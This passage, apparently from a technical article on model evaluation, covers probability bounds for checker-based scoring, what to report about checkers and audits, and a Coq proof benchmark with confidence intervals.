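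The evaluator can stop at any time, and the bounds will still be valid. They can also set a tolerance, such as 0.1%, and stop once they have processed every response or beginning of a response with a higher probability. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that processing the most probable item first reaches any tolerance with the fewest runs of the model. In tests of five open models for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text, their program proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did with the same budget.

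The method works best for short outputs, because long outputs spread the probability very thinly. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of 99%, the whole proof has a probability of about 0.004%, so the probabilities of the most likely responses add up to almost nothing and the bounds stay near 0% and 100%. These are bounds on the probability that the checker accepts a response. The lower bound also holds for the probability of a correct response if the checker is sound (accepts only correct responses), and the upper bound does if the checker is complete (accepts every correct response). The method also requires the checker to always give the same verdict on the same response.

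### What to report

Recent guidance on reporting judge-based scores applies to most checkers. Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist, and Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for checkers used in training. The following list combines their advice with the points above.

- **Verdicts:** the number of outputs accepted, rejected and left inconclusive, and how the score treats the inconclusive ones.
- **Sampling:** the number of prompts, the number of outputs per prompt, and whether a prompt counts as solved after one success in several attempts.
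- **Checker:** its name, version and mode, the time limit, the hardware, any numerical tolerance, and the rule that extracts answers from responses. For a model judge, this includes the exact prompt.
- **Audit sample:** how many outputs of each verdict people labelled, how the evaluator picked them, who labelled them, whether they saw the verdict, and how often two labellers disagreed.
- **Error rates:** s and f with intervals, measured on each model's own outputs. In a comparison, the difference in s − f between the models should have an interval too.
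- **Corrected score:** the raw score beside it, the name of the method, and an interval that covers both the scored and the labelled samples.

For the earlier example with timeouts, the report could give the counts (500 accepted, 300 rejected and 200 timed out), the range of 50% to 70% that holds if the checker's verdicts are right, and the audited estimate of 58.9% with an interval from 55% to 63%. Readers can then still use the range if they distrust the audit, and can repeat the audit if they distrust the checker.

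Ryan and colleagues set a good example in their test of Coq proofs. Before generating any proofs, they fixed the versions of the models, the software and the prompts, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each prompt so that any later change would show. They tried out the procedure on 20 theorems from projects outside the main test. They also gave confidence intervals, which matter because they tested each model on only 100 theorems. The best model proved 12, which gives an interval of about 7% to 20% for its success rate. This overlaps the interval for the second-best model, which proved 8. Three models proved none, but their true rates could be as high as about 4%.
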